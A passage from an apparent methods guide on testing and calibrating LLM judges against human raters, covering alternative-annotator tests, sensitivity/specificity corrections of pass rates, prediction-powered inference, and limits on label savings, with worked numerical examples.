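None of these measurements shows how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether agreement is sufficient. It requires at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 texts.

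Like the test in *BenGER*, this test leaves out one rater at a time and compares how closely the judge and the omitted rater match the remaining raters. Suppose that over 100 texts the judge is closer on 15, the omitted rater is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. The omitted rater then has an advantage of 5 percentage points. The judge "wins" against this rater if that advantage is significantly smaller than a margin chosen in advance.

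The margin reflects the fact that a judge costs less than a person. Calderon and colleagues use 20 points for experts, 15 for trained raters and 10 for crowdworkers. In this example the test statistic is

t = (0.05 − 0.20) / (0.59/√100) = −2.5

where 0.59 is the standard deviation of the differences. That is a clear win with the margin for experts. With the margin for crowdworkers, t is only −0.8 and the judge doesn't win. After repeating this for every rater and correcting for the number of tests, the judge passes if it wins against at least half of them. Passing therefore means that the judge isn't much worse than a typical rater, and the choice of margin defines "much".

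Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten data sets. With a plain prompt, none passed on MT-Bench or SummEval, but nearly all passed on four other data sets. When the prompt included four rated examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini passed on SummEval, probably because the examples showed them how people used the scale. Failing doesn't prove that a judge is bad. The MT-Bench data had about two ratings per comparison, so the test often had only one other person's vote to compare with.

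The SummEval results also show that a judge can give scores close to people's without being good at telling good texts from bad ones. Mistral-7B's scores correlated at only 0.12 with human scores, against 0.54 for GPT-4o. Yet on 62% of items, Mistral's score was at least as close to the other raters' scores as the omitted person's was, compared with only 48% of items for GPT-4o. The researchers attribute this partly to the uneven distribution of scores. When people give most texts a 5, a judge that gives nearly everything a 5 is usually close.

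The original test needs the same people to rate all the texts, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Its program draws three human ratings for each text, replaces one with the judge's rating, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after, repeating this on many resampled sets of texts. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If the human ratings have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the ratings that include the judge's must have an alpha significantly above 0.56.

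About 100 texts were often enough. Among 201 combinations of judge and data set, the judge passed in 71 with one standard prompting method and in 95 with whichever method worked best. The second figure may be somewhat too high, because trying several methods gives a judge several chances to pass. Judges could differ greatly. On SummEval, including Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.60 to 0.65, while including Llama-3.1-8B lowered it to 0.28.

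Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human agreement (alpha) is at least 0.2. If people barely agree, replacing one of them changes little, and in simulations even a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when alpha was below 0.1. The test also replaces only one rating in three, so a pass is weaker support for using the judge alone than for using it alongside human raters.

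### Correcting a pass rate

A judge that makes mistakes can still give a good estimate of how many texts people would pass, if the developer knows how often it makes each kind of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of good texts that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad texts that it fails, with human ratings deciding which texts are good. Then

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

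Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, took this formula from a 1978 paper on medical screening. Suppose a judge passes 70% of a chatbot's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The true rate is

(0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30/0.55

or about 55%. Counting the answers gives the same result. If 545 of 1,000 answers are good, the judge passes about 518 of them. It also passes 40% of the 455 bad ones, or 182, for a total of 700.

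The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the developer estimates sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of ratings and dividing by 0.55 nearly doubles any error. If people rated 100 good and 100 bad answers and the judge marked 1,000, Lee's formula for the interval would give about 55% plus or minus 10 points. Having people rate 200 randomly chosen answers, without using the judge, would give plus or minus 7 points.

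The judge therefore has to be quite accurate before it improves on the human ratings alone. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can judge unlimited texts. Both must then exceed about 0.85 even in the most favourable case, when half the texts are good. If both are 0.90, the judge helps when the true share of good texts is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

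The correction also assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the rated sample as on the texts under test. This is risky when a developer measures them on one system's outputs and applies them to another's. The formula then divides the difference between the two systems' judged rates by the same number, so it can enlarge a false difference but can't reverse it.

Fiedler found an extreme case in biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but scored 12.7 points lower when Mistral Large judged the answers. Applying the same correction to both models widened that gap to 33 points. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better with Qwen's. Correcting each model separately made the estimated difference too imprecise to use. Fiedler recommends that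 researchers publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with uncertainty intervals, and make weaker claims when sensitivity or specificity differs between systems.

### Correcting an average score

Ratings on a scale need a different correction, known as prediction-powered inference. The judge scores all the texts, people rate a random sample of them, and the developer adds the average difference:

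corrected mean = judge's mean on all texts + mean of (human score − judge's score) on the sample

Suppose the judge's mean over 1,000 texts is 4.3. On 100 other texts from the same source, people score 0.6 points lower than the judge on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The corrected mean is 4.3 − 0.6 = 3.7. If the judge's own scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error is

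1.96 × √(1.0²/100 + 0.8²/1,000)

or about 0.2. Nearly all of this comes from the 100 human ratings, so having the judge score another 10,000 texts would hardly help.

The judge saves human work only if the differences between human and judge scores vary less than the human scores do. If both have a standard deviation of 1.0, the average human score over the 100 texts has the same margin of 0.2, and the judge has added nothing. When human and judge scores have the same spread, this correction helps only if their correlation is above 0.5.

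Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a version that gives the judge less weight when its correlation with people is low. With the best weight, it is never less precise than the human ratings alone. If judge scores are unlimited, the value of each human rating rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between human and judge scores on single texts. At a correlation of 0.5, 100 human ratings are worth 133. At 0.7 they are worth 196, and at 0.9 they are worth 526.

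This method requires the rated sample to resemble the texts under test. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 75% of a sample in which 75% of the texts are good, because it wrongly passes as many texts as it wrongly fails. The correction is therefore zero. On new texts of which only 50% are good, the judge passes 60%, so the estimate stays 10 points too high. The pass-rate formula gives the right answer, (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 0.50, because it doesn't depend on the share of good texts in the sample. Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage in simulations.

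### The limit on savings

Dorner and colleagues also proved that if the judge is no more accurate at a task than the model it evaluates, no correction method that gives unbiased estimates from right-or-wrong verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-option questions and gets 900 right. A judge that is also right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the model's, marks the answers by comparing them with its own. It flags 90 of the model's 100 wrong answers but also 90 of its right ones, so only half of the flagged answers are wrong. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth is about 0.62, which means that 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as 164 human labels alone. If the model improves and the judge doesn't, most of the flagged answers will be right.

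In the worst case, such a judge can reverse a ranking. If two models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some that it gets wrong, the judge marks those extra correct answers as errors. The better model has more of them, so it gets the lower score.

The limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. In experiments on multiple-choice questions and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings of more than half, and found them only when one of the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. A judge with a reliable reference answer may save more, because it can be more accurate than the model it grades.

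### Whether calibration is worth the cost

One objection to calibration is that it requires paying for human ratings, which developers use LLM judges to avoid. The same raters can also be hard to find again. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts rate how models handle executives' decisions, notes that adding newer models to the benchmark becomes infeasible once the researchers lose access to those experts.

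The objection is strongest when the developer needs one average for one system. In the pass-rate example, 200 human ratings alone gave a better estimate than 200 combined with 1,000 judge verdicts. A developer in that position should probably pay for the ratings and not use the judge.

Calibration makes more sense when a team will use a protocol many times. At the price that Popov and colleagues estimated for professional linguists, two ratings for each of 200 segments would cost about $2,000, compared with $49,000 for one person to rate 10,000 segments. The team can reuse those 200 segments to check each new judge model. It can't reuse them as freely for new systems, so calibration saves less when a project compares many different systems. Without calibration, the team doesn't know whether the judge's errors are larger than the differences it wants to measure.

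How much calibration a judge needs depends partly on the size of the difference between the versions being compared. If the judge and people give the same verdict on 85% of comparisons, the win rates they give a version can't differ by more than 15 percentage points. When the judge prefers version A in 80% of comparisons, people must prefer it in at least 65%, so a rough estimate of agreement is enough to choose A. When the judge prefers A in 55%, people could prefer it in anywhere from 40% to 70%, so the choice depends on careful calibration. Dorner and colleagues calculate that reliably ranking models a few points apart would take more than 99% agreement for each model if nothing else is known about the judge's errors.

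A light check is also reasonable when mistakes are easy to undo, such as when a writer uses the judge to sort drafts and then reads the best ones. It is also reasonable when the task has a dependable answer key, or when the team has made only a small change to a protocol it already calibrated on similar texts. One person might read 50 random texts alongside the judge's scores, looking for serious mistakes. Even if the reader finds none, the true rate of serious mistakes could be as high as about 6%. That may be acceptable for sorting drafts, but not for deciding which medical advice reaches patients.
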